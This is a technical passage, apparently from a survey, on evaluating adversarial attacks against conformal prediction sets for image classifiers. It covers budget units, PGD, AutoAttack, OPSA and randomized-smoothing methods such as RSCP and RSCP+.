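Cohen and colleagues argue that a given ℓ2 radius means less on a larger image. A classifier for small images can be applied to images twice as wide and twice as high by first averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels. The averaging at least halves the ℓ2 length of any change to the image, so the new classifier is provably robust at twice the original radius without further training.

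The same reasoning applies to 7 × 7 blocks, which reduce an image 224 pixels wide to one 32 pixels wide. A radius of 0.125 at CIFAR's size corresponds to 0.875 at ImageNet's. The customary ImageNet budget of 0.25 is well below that, yet it left an undefended ResNet-50 wrong on about four images in five. The network evidently responds to fine detail that averaging would have removed, and there are 1,000 possible labels, so scaling the radius by seven doesn't make the two benchmarks equally difficult. Averaging leaves an ℓ∞ limit unchanged, since the mean of changes of at most 8/255 is itself at most 8/255.

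### Raw pixels and standardised pixels

Most networks take standardised images as input. For each colour, the programmer subtracts the dataset's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which is about 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on ImageNet. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the size of a change to a pixel, but dividing by 0.20 makes the change five times larger. An attack with a budget of 0.125 on standardised CIFAR-10 images can therefore change the raw pixels by only 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.025.

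Cohen and colleagues faced this problem when they compared their method with earlier networks. The earlier researchers had divided the pixel values by 0.225, which makes the ℓ2 training budgets of one set of CIFAR-10 networks (0.157, 0.628 and 2.51) look large beside 0.125. In raw pixels, 0.628 becomes 0.141, about the same as Zargarbashi and colleagues' 0.14. Cohen and colleagues used the earlier units for this comparison and warn that the resulting radii are not comparable with those elsewhere in their paper.

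Gendler and colleagues' budgets of 0.125 and 0.25 are almost certainly in raw pixel units, although a passage in their supplement that mentions only normalising the images could suggest otherwise. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they downloaded Cohen and colleagues' networks, in which the first layer standardises the images, and they built a similar layer into their own CIFAR-100 network. The code in *architectures.py*, a file from a public repository that appears to reuse Cohen and colleagues' model code, joins the standardising layer and the ResNet into one network, so an attack on that network acts on raw pixels.

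Standardising the images while loading them makes an attack with the same budget of 0.125 about five times weaker, and the results table will not show the difference. A paper's code shows whether the images are standardised before or after the attack.

### Reporting a curve instead of one budget

A ranking at one budget can reverse at another, so a researcher who reports only one budget may unintentionally determine the winner. In Gendler and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an undefended DenseNet classified 95.42% of clean images correctly, slightly more than VGG-19. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.125, the DenseNet's accuracy fell to 23.28%, while VGG-19 was still right more than half the time. Cohen and colleagues found a similar reversal in certified accuracy, which was higher at small radii for networks with little added noise and at large radii for networks with more noise.

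The curve needs a point at zero because most images in normal use are clean, and that point shows the drawbacks of protection on those images. On clean images, RSCP's coverage was above its 90% target and its sets were about as large as under attack. Points between zero and the assumed budget also matter, because Qian and Xing's results for networks trained on single-step attacks include cases where a weaker attack did more harm than the one used for calibration.

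Testing beyond the budget that a method assumes is also useful, because an attacker could well exceed it and the guarantee no longer applies there. Such tests show whether coverage falls gradually or sharply. Gendler and colleagues also ran the noise-averaged score without raising the threshold, which amounts to assuming a budget of zero, and attacked it at their usual budgets. With the HPS score, coverage was 86.78% on CIFAR-10, 87.10% on CIFAR-100 and 88.12% on ImageNet. Ordinary conformal prediction had far lower coverage on undefended networks, though part of the difference comes from training on noisy images.

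For each result, a useful table would give both the budget the method assumes and the budget the attacker has. For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR, budgets of 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 would include the values commonly used for both.

### Budgets on scores instead of pixels

Some conformal methods define the budget as a limit on the distance between two distributions of scores. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, assume that the distance between the distributions of calibration and test scores is at most a known number γ. With the Wasserstein distance, γ limits how far the scores move on average. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance allows a small fraction of scores to move any distance while the rest move only slightly.

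These budgets describe an attack's effect on the scores, so γ and ε don't belong on the same axis. The same ℓ2 change of 0.125 may barely move one network's scores and push another's from 0.05 to 0.95. An average shift of 0.05 may mean that every score rises by 0.05, or that the score rises from 0 to 1 for one image in twenty. Converting ε to γ requires a proof of how far a pixel change can move the score. If the score changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 change, then γ = L · ε is large enough. But finding a small L is the same hard problem that pixel-based methods face.

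A defender also cannot estimate the distance using clean data. Gendler and colleagues tried this with a related method from Cauchois and colleagues, which sets its budget as an *f-divergence*, a measure of how much the probabilities of different scores change. They estimated the budget from the available data, then attacked CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.125. Coverage fell below 90% for the network trained on clean images and for two networks trained with small amounts of noise. It stayed at or above 90% for a network trained with more noise, though no theorem guaranteed this. The estimate could not account for an attack that was absent from the data. Researchers can still compare the two kinds of method by running the same pixel attack against both and reporting γ as a setting.

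### What a norm ball leaves out

All of this assumes that the attacker's changes stay within a ball around the image. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption is often unrealistic. A slight rotation or shift can fool a network even though it moves the image far outside the usual ball, and an attacker can switch to a norm that the proof doesn't cover. The paper also argues that current proofs often cover too small a radius to rule out attacks that nobody could see.

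Cullen and colleagues' most distinctive argument is that a certificate doesn't show whether an image has been attacked. It shows that the predicted label stays the same throughout a ball around the image, which can also be true of an attacked image with the wrong label. In their extreme case, a classifier gives every image the same label with the same confidence, so every image gets a certificate even though most of the labels are wrong. They also warn that an attacker who sees the certificates learns where to search, and that the word "guarantee" may lead users to drop other precautions, resulting in what they call "security theater".

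Zargarbashi and colleagues' account of certificates provides a reply. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most r, and the model predicts the same label for every image within r of the one it receives. The original image is within r of the received one, so it gets the same label, and the attack has not changed the prediction. If an attacker did change a certified image's label, they must have changed the image by more than r. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction is stable if the attacker stays within the limit, so much of the disagreement is about whether real attackers do.

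Conformal prediction also partly addresses the objection about wrong labels. Robust coverage concerns the true label, so a classifier that treats every image alike could achieve it only with sets that contain nearly every label.

Neither reply helps with rotations and shifts. If neighbouring values in a CIFAR image typically differ by 0.05, shifting the image sideways by one pixel changes it by about 2.8 in ℓ2 norm. This is 22 times the usual budget of 0.125, even though the image looks the same.

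## Fixed attacks and attacks aimed at the prediction set

A norm and a budget limit how much an attacker can change an image, but the attacker also needs an objective. Researchers designed most published attacks to test ordinary classifiers, so the objective is usually to make the network's top label wrong. In conformal prediction papers, a *fixed attack* is one of these attacks run without adapting it to the method under test. An *adaptive attack* targets that method's score, randomness and threshold.

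### What an attacker can aim for

Suppose the network gives label k the probability p_k(x̃) on an altered image x̃, and the label's score is s(x̃, k). The true label is y and the threshold is τ. An attacker could try to solve any of three problems, each over all images x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε:

- To change the top label, maximize the largest p_k(x̃) among the wrong labels minus p_y(x̃). The attack succeeds if the result is above 0.
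- To push the true label out of the prediction set, maximize s(x̃, y). The attack succeeds if the result is above τ.
- To enlarge the prediction set, maximize the number of labels k with s(x̃, k) ≤ τ.

The three-label example from the first section shows how these aims differ. In that example, label 1 was correct and the HPS threshold was 0.60, so a label needed a probability of at least 0.40 to enter the set.

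| Probabilities of labels 1, 2 and 3 | Top label | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.42, 0.03 (clean) | right | labels 1 and 2 |
| 0.48, 0.49, 0.03 | wrong | labels 1 and 2 |
| 0.39, 0.31, 0.30 | right | empty |
| 0.30, 0.65, 0.05 | wrong | label 2 only |

An attacker who lowers label 1 to 0.48 fools the classifier but leaves the prediction set unchanged. Lowering it to 0.39 and spreading the rest evenly empties the set, yet the attack would count as a failure in an accuracy test.

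No attack can enlarge the set in this example, because at most two labels can have a probability of 0.40 or more. If an attack makes the probabilities of ten labels nearly equal, this set becomes empty, while an APS set with a threshold of 0.9 contains nine of the ten labels.

### Why plain PGD suits HPS better than APS

PGD normally maximizes the *cross-entropy loss*, −log p_y(x̃), where p_y(x̃) is the model's probability for the true label. The HPS score of the true label is 1 − p_y(x̃), so the loss equals −log(1 − HPS) and the same image maximizes both. The gradient of the loss is the gradient of the score divided by p_y(x̃), which changes its length but not its direction. PGD usually uses only the direction, so it takes the same steps for both.

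Plain PGD therefore already attacks coverage when the score is HPS, provided it runs all its steps and doesn't stop once the top label changes. Gendler and colleagues used an attack that targeted coverage when they measured a fall to 27.27% on CIFAR-10.

An attack with the right objective can still search poorly. When the network gives the true label a probability very close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under an improved PGD with cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under a broader set of attacks. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant before computing the gradient made PGD much more effective, even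 though it doesn't change which label the network ranks first.

For APS, maximizing cross-entropy can pick the wrong image. The APS score includes the probability of every label ranked above the true one, so it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose an attacker can reach either of these two images:

| | True label | Label 2 | Label 3 | Cross-entropy | APS score of the true label |
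|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.45 + 0.30u |
| Image B | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 1.14 | 0.67 + 0.32u |

PGD selects image A over image B because image A has the higher loss. With a threshold of 0.80, the prediction set for image A includes the true label for every value of the random number u, but the set for image B excludes it whenever u is above about 0.41, or 59% of the time.

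The disagreement disappears once an attack pushes the true label's probability close to zero. With K labels, at most K − 1 rank below the true one, and each has a smaller probability, so the labels ranked above it hold at least 1 − K · p_y(x̃) in total. If the true label's probability is 0.001, the APS score is at least 0.99 on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet, with 1,000 labels, the lower bound is 0. Using plain PGD against APS is therefore most questionable when there are many labels, or when a small budget or a well-defended network keeps the true label's probability from falling far.

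An attack aimed directly at APS has to handle abrupt changes in the score when a wrong label overtakes the true one. The attacker can replace the yes-or-no comparison with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the wrong label overtakes. RAPS gives the attacker another reason to push the true label down the ranking, because its penalty grows with rank.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Fixed attacks have often been unreliable even for testing top-label accuracy. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues showed that some defences worked mainly by making gradients useless to the attacker, and they found ways around this. Testers then began to design attacks for each defence, known as adaptive attacks, but in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke several defences whose designers had already tested them this way.

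Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning:

1. APGD with cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and then continues from the best image found so far.
2. APGD with a loss that compares the raw outputs of the true label and a chosen wrong label. It tries nine wrong labels in turn, and its loss is a ratio, so the rounding problem doesn't arise.
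3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the top label.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. It gets 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 published networks without random components. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

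*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. If anyone finds a stronger attack, the leaderboard also lists the lower accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

RobustBench does not accept classifiers whose output is random. Croce and colleagues explain that noise makes gradients unreliable, so standard attacks become much weaker even if the network is no more robust. They add that the predicted label can differ between runs on the same image, which changes the meaning of robust accuracy. RobustBench also excludes classifiers with zero gradients and those that run an optimization loop for every image.

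This rule excludes classifiers that add fresh noise to each image, as many certified conformal methods do. Researchers can still apply ordinary conformal prediction to a network from RobustBench, but its leaderboard rank does not indicate how large its prediction sets will be. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments with 100-step PGD, a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, had higher accuracy under attack than one with standard adversarial training (32.07% against 28.49%), but it also had larger sets (27.60 labels against 23.79).

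### Images that AutoAttack leaves unchanged

AutoAttack's code starts from a copy of the clean images and replaces an image only if one of its four attacks changes the top label from right to wrong. It therefore returns the clean image if all four attacks fail or if the network had already misclassified that image.

AutoAttack skips images that the model already misclassifies, which saves time and does not affect the accuracy figure. For prediction sets it is a serious problem, because many of the "attacked" images are unchanged. Gendler and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified 75.69% of clean ImageNet images correctly, while the prediction sets contained the true label for 90%. On at least 14% of images, therefore, the top label was wrong but the set contained the true label. AutoAttack would leave all of these unchanged, so coverage measured on the images it returns could not fall below about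 14%, however strong its attacks were. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 71.03%, the floor is about 19%.

Even when AutoAttack changes an image, the change may have little effect on the prediction set. Once one attack fools the network, AutoAttack doesn't run the later attacks on that image, although they might have pushed the true label further down the ranking. Croce and Hein note that FAB returns images on or very near the boundary where the top label changes. The true label of such an image is almost tied for first place, so a set of two or more labels will probably still contain it.

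To use these attacks against coverage, an experimenter can run each one to the end on every image and keep the version of the image with the highest true-label score.

### OPSA, an attack on set size

Bao and colleagues designed an attack to enlarge prediction sets, called OPSA for "optimal size attack", in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*. The number of labels in a set changes only in whole steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. OPSA replaces it with a soft count:

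M(x̃) = sum over all labels k of σ((f_k(x̃) − t) / T)

Here f_k is the network's output for label k, t is the cut-off a label must reach to enter the set, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The smaller T is, the closer M comes to the number of labels in the set.

The attacker doesn't know the defender's cut-off, so OPSA uses the true label's output, f_y(x̃), in its place. It maximizes a soft count of the labels that rank at least as high as the true one, which is roughly the size of the smallest HPS set that still contains the true label. This differs from enlarging the set at a fixed threshold, because if the defender had calibrated on clean images, raising many wrong labels above the true one could push the true label out of the set rather than enlarge it.

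Bao and colleagues attacked both the calibration and the test images, so the threshold was not fixed and coverage stayed near 90%. The outcome of interest was set size. They tested a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after several kinds of adversarial training, using an HPS-type score and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They kept 20% of each test set for calibration. The table gives accuracy and average set size for the networks trained with TRADES. The number after PGD or OPSA is the number of steps.

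| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 set size | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.84% | 1.51 | 51.55% | 8.81 |
| Square Attack | 54.54% | 2.16 | 28.99% | 11.61 |
| AutoAttack | 48.70% | 2.66 | 24.34% | 13.70 |
| FGSM | 54.81% | 3.59 | 30.23% | 28.27 |
| PGD-10 | 50.76% | 3.96 | 26.70% | 32.05 |
| PGD-40 | 50.75% | 3.97 | 26.67% | 32.04 |
| OPSA-10 | 51.58% | 4.02 | 27.60% | 32.30 |

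AutoAttack lowered accuracy the most on both datasets, but it enlarged the prediction sets much less than FGSM, a single-step attack. The most likely explanation is that AutoAttack left many images unchanged. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy from 77.84% to 48.70%, so it fooled the network on 29% of the images. If Bao and colleagues used the images that the AutoAttack package returns, the other 71% were unchanged.

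Their figures for a network trained on PGD images support this. On CIFAR-10, its coverage was 89.40% both on clean images and under AutoAttack, while its average set size rose only from 4.15 to 4.16 labels. AutoAttack fooled the network on just 7% of the images, all of which it had originally classified correctly, and apparently none of their true labels dropped out of the prediction sets. Under PGD-10, the average set size grew to 4.46 labels.

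Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, sets for their network with standard adversarial training averaged 14.29 labels under AutoAttack and 23.79 under 100-step PGD, although AutoAttack lowered accuracy further. They concluded that a stronger attack can produce smaller sets. This is possible, but AutoAttack fooled this network on only 44% of the images, so here too most of the images it returned were probably clean. A fair test would compare the two attacks on images that both had altered.

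#### How much OPSA adds to PGD

Prediction sets are usually only slightly larger under OPSA than under PGD. For the TRADES network, the difference is 0.05 labels on CIFAR-10 and about 0.25 on CIFAR-100, where the reported standard deviations are about 0.2. The difference is largest for BETA-AT, a network trained on images from the BETA attack, which maximizes a wrong label's lead over the true one. On CIFAR-10, its sets average 7.34 labels under OPSA and 6.84 under PGD-40. On CIFAR-100, they average 75.25 and 71.12.

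Even these gaps may come from OPSA's optimizer rather than its new objective, because OPSA uses Adam, which adapts the size of each step, and PGD does not. Running PGD with Adam, or OPSA with PGD's steps, would separate the two effects. In a CIFAR-100 timing test on the TRADES network, ten steps of OPSA took 25 seconds, 40 steps of PGD took 24 seconds, and AutoAttack took 2,017 seconds.

An experiment with T also raises doubts about the soft count, because the attack worked at least as well when its objective barely resembled set size. Against a CIFAR-100 network trained on OPSA images, OPSA produced sets of 22.06 labels at T = 0.001, 33.30 at T = 1 and 33.50 at T = 1,000. At T = 1,000 the curve is nearly straight, so the attack just maximizes the average output over all labels minus the true label's output, which is not a count. At T = 0.001 the objective is closest to the real count, but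 the curve is flat almost everywhere and the gradient vanishes.

#### Where OPSA is not the strongest attack

OPSA did not produce the largest sets for every network. For BETA-AT, it produced larger sets than PGD but smaller ones than AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, BETA-AT's sets averaged 7.34 labels under OPSA and 7.71 under AutoAttack.

BETA-AT's sets, however, averaged 7.06 labels on clean images but only 3.20 under FGSM, so it handled some attacked images better than clean ones, as did some of the networks in Qian and Xing's experiments. An attack that leaves most images clean then looks strong against BETA-AT, because its sets are larger on clean images. The accuracy tables can't be used to check this, because most of the figures for BETA-AT on CIFAR-10 are identical to those for a different network on CIFAR-100, which suggests a copying error.

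The other exceptions are networks trained on OPSA images. Against the main version of this defence on CIFAR-10, PGD produced sets averaging 3.24 labels and OPSA produced sets averaging 3.11. Testing the defence only with OPSA would have made it look slightly better than it was. Researchers should compare defences by the largest average set size that any of the attacks produces against each one.

### An attack that maximizes entropy

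Liu and colleagues tried another way to make a network uncertain. Their attack maximizes the *entropy* of its probabilities,

H = −(sum over all labels k of p_k(x̃) · log p_k(x̃))

which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels have the same. It uses 100 steps of PGD and the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Unlike cross-entropy, it doesn't involve the true label. They tested it on CIFAR-100 with APS, again attacking the calibration images too. Average set sizes were:

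| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 23.79 | 23.82 | 14.29 |
| FAT, which evens out robustness between classes | 23.54 | 23.87 | 13.60 |
| TRADES | 27.60 | 27.67 | 12.22 |

Liu and colleagues also trained nine variants of these networks to give smaller prediction sets. Across all 12 networks, the two PGD attacks gave average set sizes within half a label of each other, which is less than the typical variation between runs.

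This agreement is surprising because very different images can maximize the two objectives. Cross-entropy is highest when the network is certain of a wrong label, where entropy is close to zero. On adversarially trained networks, a budget of 8/255 is perhaps too small for PGD to reach that point, so both attacks spread the probabilities over many labels. On an undefended network, the entropy attack might behave quite differently.

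Together with the OPSA results, this suggests that plain PGD is a reasonable test of set size for adversarially trained networks, as long as the experimenter also attacks the calibration images. It gives little information about attacks on a threshold fixed in advance.

### Attacks on scores that use random noise

Many robust conformal methods score an image by adding random noise to it. RSCP, for example, averages the score over many noisy copies. Plain PGD is poorly suited to attacking these methods because it follows the network's gradient at the image itself, while the averaged score depends on the network's behavior at the noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 typically moves an image by about 28 in the ℓ2 norm, more than a hundred times an attack budget of 0.25.

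Hadi Salman and colleagues published an attack for this situation in 2019. Papers refer to it as SmoothAdv or PGDSmooth. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw m random noise patterns η₁, …, η_m and add each to the current image.
2. Run the network on all m noisy copies and average the true label's probability.
3. Compute the gradient of −log of that average with respect to the image.
4. Move the image in the direction of the gradient, and bring it back within the budget if necessary.

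The attacker uses the noise only to choose the direction, then submits the altered image without it. The defender then adds fresh noise. Each step takes m times as much computation as a step of plain PGD.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. Suppose the true label's probability is 0.40 on both noisy copies of one image, and 0.01 and 0.99 on the two copies of another. The average HPS score is 0.60 for the first image and 0.50 for the second, so an attacker on RSCP should choose the first. An attacker who took the logarithm of each copy's probability before averaging would get average losses of 0.92 and 2.31 and choose the second.

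AutoAttack also needs changes for random classifiers. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step of APGD and accepted a change from Square Attack only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They tested nine random configurations, and accuracy was below the published figure every time, by more than 10 percentage points in seven cases. One defence's accuracy fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

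AutoAttack still has a weakness in how it decides that an attack has succeeded. *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that it checks each altered image with a single run of the network. If the network gets an image wrong one time in ten, AutoAttack may happen to test the image on that run, count the attack as a success and stop working on the image, even though the next nine runs would mostly be right.

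In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) measured coverage on CIFAR-10 with clean calibration images. They used PGDSmooth against the methods that add noise and plain PGD against ordinary conformal prediction. They say that PGDSmooth is the stronger attack on smoothed scores, so using plain PGD on every method would have favoured the noise-based ones, but they give no figures for the difference.

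PGDSmooth isn't an exact match for every noise-based method either. It targets an average, while the binary-certificate method of Zargarbashi and Bojchevski uses a quantile of the noisy scores, and the method in *One Sample is Enough* uses a single noisy copy. With a single copy, whether the set contains the true label depends on the noise, and Zargarbashi and colleagues define the attacker's aim as lowering the probability that it does. They also warn that their guarantee relies on the noise being random, and that an attacker can break coverage if the noise stays fixed. This would happen if a developer reset the random seed before every image.

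### Checking that an attack is strong enough

Coverage measured under an attack is only an upper bound on worst-case coverage, so a weak attack makes every method look better. An experimenter can't prove that an attack is the strongest possible, but several checks can expose one that is clearly too weak.

The easiest way to check whether an attack is strong enough is to run it for more steps. In Bao and colleagues' experiment on the TRADES network, increasing PGD from 10 steps to 40 raised the average set size only from 3.96 to 3.97 labels. This suggests that 10 steps were enough but doesn't prove it, because Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off too early, whatever the step size, and that APGD reached higher losses on the same networks. Experimenters should therefore also vary the step size and check whether the true label's score is still rising when the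 attack ends.

Restarts help when the search gets stuck. The attacker starts from several random points within the budget and keeps the most damaging result for each image. This can take a lot of computation. AutoAttack failed to improve on only one published result, falling short by 0.03 percentage points, and that result came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

Changing an attack's objective often strengthens it more than repeating the same search. One CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's test had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, but 0% under APGD aimed at particular wrong labels. Useful objectives for attacking coverage include cross-entropy, the true label's score, and the lead of each of several wrong labels over the true one. The experimenter then keeps the altered image with the highest true-label score.

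A gradient-free attack shows whether misleading gradients are protecting the network. It is usually weaker than PGD, so if it does more damage, the gradients are misleading. Croce and Hein tested a defence on which FAB had no effect, leaving accuracy at 79.28%. The two versions of APGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack, which is gradient-free, reduced it to 20.44%.

Testing a budget far above the one of interest also helps show whether an attack works. An attacker who can change every pixel completely can replace a dog with a truck, so coverage should collapse unless the sets contain nearly every label. If coverage stays high with small sets, the attack isn't working.

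Each method in a comparison needs an attack tuned with the same care. For a noise-based method, the experimenter can increase the number of noisy copies per step until coverage stops falling, and for ordinary conformal prediction, the same effort can go into restarts and other objectives. Using identical code for every method isn't enough, because plain PGD works well against HPS but poorly against a noise-averaged score. Giving each attack the same number of steps isn't enough either, because a noisy gradient takes more computation to estimate.

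## Guarantees obtained by adding random noise to the input

Certified coverage depends on a provable limit on how much an attack can raise the true label's score. For an ordinary neural network, the provable limit is usually too large to be useful, because a tiny change to the image can switch the output from one label to another.

*Randomized smoothing* avoids this problem by replacing the score with an average. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds independent random noise to each, scores them all and takes the mean. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the mean much for any network. Cohen and colleagues used this idea to certify single labels, and Gendler and colleagues extended it to prediction sets with randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). Later methods keep RSCP's central inequality but change what they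 average or how they account for the limited number of copies.

### How far an attack can move an average

Let S(x, y) be any score between 0 and 1, such as HPS. Add noise v to the image, drawing each of its values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The averaged score is

p(x, y) = E[S(x + v, y)]

where E is the expectation over the noise. An attacker moves the image by a distance ε in the ℓ2 norm and wants to raise this average as far as possible.

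The proof assumes nothing about the network and uses the worst possible score function with the same average over noisy copies of the clean image. This function should be high wherever noisy copies of the attacked image land more often than noisy copies of the clean one. With normal noise, these regions are furthest along the direction of the attack, so the worst function equals 1 beyond some plane perpendicular to that direction and 0 on the other side.

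Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. If the plane lies at distance t from the clean image, noisy copies land beyond it with probability 1 − Φ(t/σ). Setting this equal to p(x, y) gives t = −σ · Φ⁻¹(p(x, y)). The attack brings the image closer to the plane by ε, which raises the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x, y)) + ε/σ). No other function with the same clean average does worse, so

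p(x̃, y) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x, y)) + ε/σ) for every x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ε

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides turns this into a simple statement: the quantity Φ⁻¹(p) rises by at most ε/σ.

### RSCP raises the threshold by ε/σ

RSCP uses Φ⁻¹(p) as its score. The defender computes this score for the clean calibration images, finds the threshold by the usual rule, and adds ε/σ to it. No attack within the budget can raise the true label's score by more than ε/σ, so coverage stays at 90% or above.

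Suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.60 on the averaged HPS scores, and ε/σ is 0.5. The threshold then rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.60) + 0.5) ≈ Φ(0.75) ≈ 0.77. This lowers the average probability required for a label to enter the set from 0.40 to about 0.23. The increase in the threshold is smaller near the ends of the scale. For example, a threshold of 0.95 rises only to about 0.98.

If the defender leaves the threshold unchanged, the same inequality also gives a lower bound on coverage under attack. The bound is roughly the share of calibration images whose scores lie at least ε/σ below the threshold. This keeps the sets small, but the defender can't choose the guaranteed coverage and learns it only after calibration.

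### Choosing the amount of noise

More noise makes ε/σ smaller, so the threshold rises less. It also hides more of the image, so the network gives the true label a lower probability even without an attack. Training the network on noisy images reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Yan and colleagues varied σ on CIFAR-10, using the HPS score and a fixed budget of 0.125. RSCP's sets averaged 1.999 labels at σ = 0.125, 2.108 at 0.25, 2.573 at 0.5 and 3.780 at 1, so the weakest noise gave the smallest sets at this small budget. The same noise level would fail badly at a larger budget. At a budget of 0.5, for example, ε/σ is 4, which raises a threshold of 0.60 to 0.99999.

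Comparing methods at a single noise level σ can favour whichever method suits that level. It is fairer to tune σ for each method and budget, on images not used for calibration or testing.

### The average is only an estimate

The inequality holds only for the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute. The defender instead runs the network on m noisy copies of the input and uses the mean of the outputs. Gendler and colleagues knew this and left a bound on the resulting error to future work. Yan and colleagues pointed out that the certificate is invalid without such a bound.

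On clean images, ordinary coverage holds because the defender estimates every score in the same way, which makes the estimates exchangeable. Coverage can fail under attack because an unlucky draw of noise can make the estimate rise between the clean test image and the attacked one by more than the bound set by ε/σ.

Such sampling errors are usually small. With 256 noisy copies, the standard error of a mean of scores between 0 and 1 is at most 0.031. The flaw is in RSCP's proof. Its measured coverage under attack stayed above 90%, and no experiment has shown that its prediction sets fail at the usual budgets.

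The threshold depends on every calibration image, so the obvious fix is to bound the error for each one. Yan and colleagues considered this impractical. If each of 10,000 bounds holds with probability 0.999, and the errors are independent, the probability that all of them hold is only 0.0045%.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because the width of a bound grows very slowly with the required confidence. Cutting the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in ten million makes the usual bound only about 1.5 times as wide, and 10,000 such bounds then all hold at once 99.9% of the time. Two later methods, CAS and BinCP, use this approach.

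### The RSCP+ correction

Yan and colleagues' own fix, RSCP+, uses the estimate itself as the score. Conformal prediction allows random scores, such as the one in APS, so the threshold needs no error bound. Only the averages for the attacked image and the clean test image, which the defender never sees, still need one.

For both, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the mean of m independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expectation by more than

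b = √(ln(1/β) / (2m))

with probability at most β, and likewise falls short of it. Writing p̂ for the estimated average and τ for the threshold, a label k enters the set if

p̂(x̃, k) − b ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + ε/σ)

Each bound may fail with probability β, so the defender calibrates for coverage of 1 − α + 2β instead of 1 − α. With β = 0.001 and a 90% target, the calibrated coverage is 90.2%.

The extra 0.2 points have little effect, but b has a large one because it is added twice. With the threshold of 0.60 used earlier, ε/σ = 0.5 and 256 copies, b is 0.116. Adding b to the threshold gives 0.716, the allowance for the attack raises this to 0.858, and adding b again gives a cut-off of about 0.97. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of copies.

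| Noisy copies | b | Cut-off for a threshold of 0.60 | Threshold above which every label enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact average | 0 | 0.77 | none below 1 |
| 256 | 0.116 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| 2,048 | 0.041 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

With a cut-off of 0.97, a label needs an average probability of only 0.03 to enter the set, compared with 0.23 when the average is exact. As the last column shows, with 256 copies, a threshold above about 0.64 pushes the cut-off past 1, the highest score a label can have, so every prediction set contains every label.

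Yan and colleagues used the usual ℓ2 attack budgets ε and set the noise level σ to 2ε on all three datasets. With 256 noisy copies of each input and the original HPS and APS scores, RSCP+ returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

### Changing the score: PTT and RCT

To get usable sets, Yan and colleagues changed the score before averaging it. Raising the threshold admits all labels whose scores lie between the old threshold and the new one, so it does the least damage when few scores lie there. Their *post-training transformation* (PTT) thins out the scores near the threshold in two steps:

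1. Replace each score by its rank among the true-label scores of 500 additional labelled images, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
2. Put the rank r through a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−400(r − 0.9))).

A rank of 0.89 becomes 0.02, 0.90 becomes 0.5 and 0.91 becomes 0.98, so nearly every noisy copy gets a score close to 0 or 1. PTT keeps the scores in the same order, apart from ties, so it would not change ordinary conformal prediction. It matters here because the scores are averaged after the transformation.

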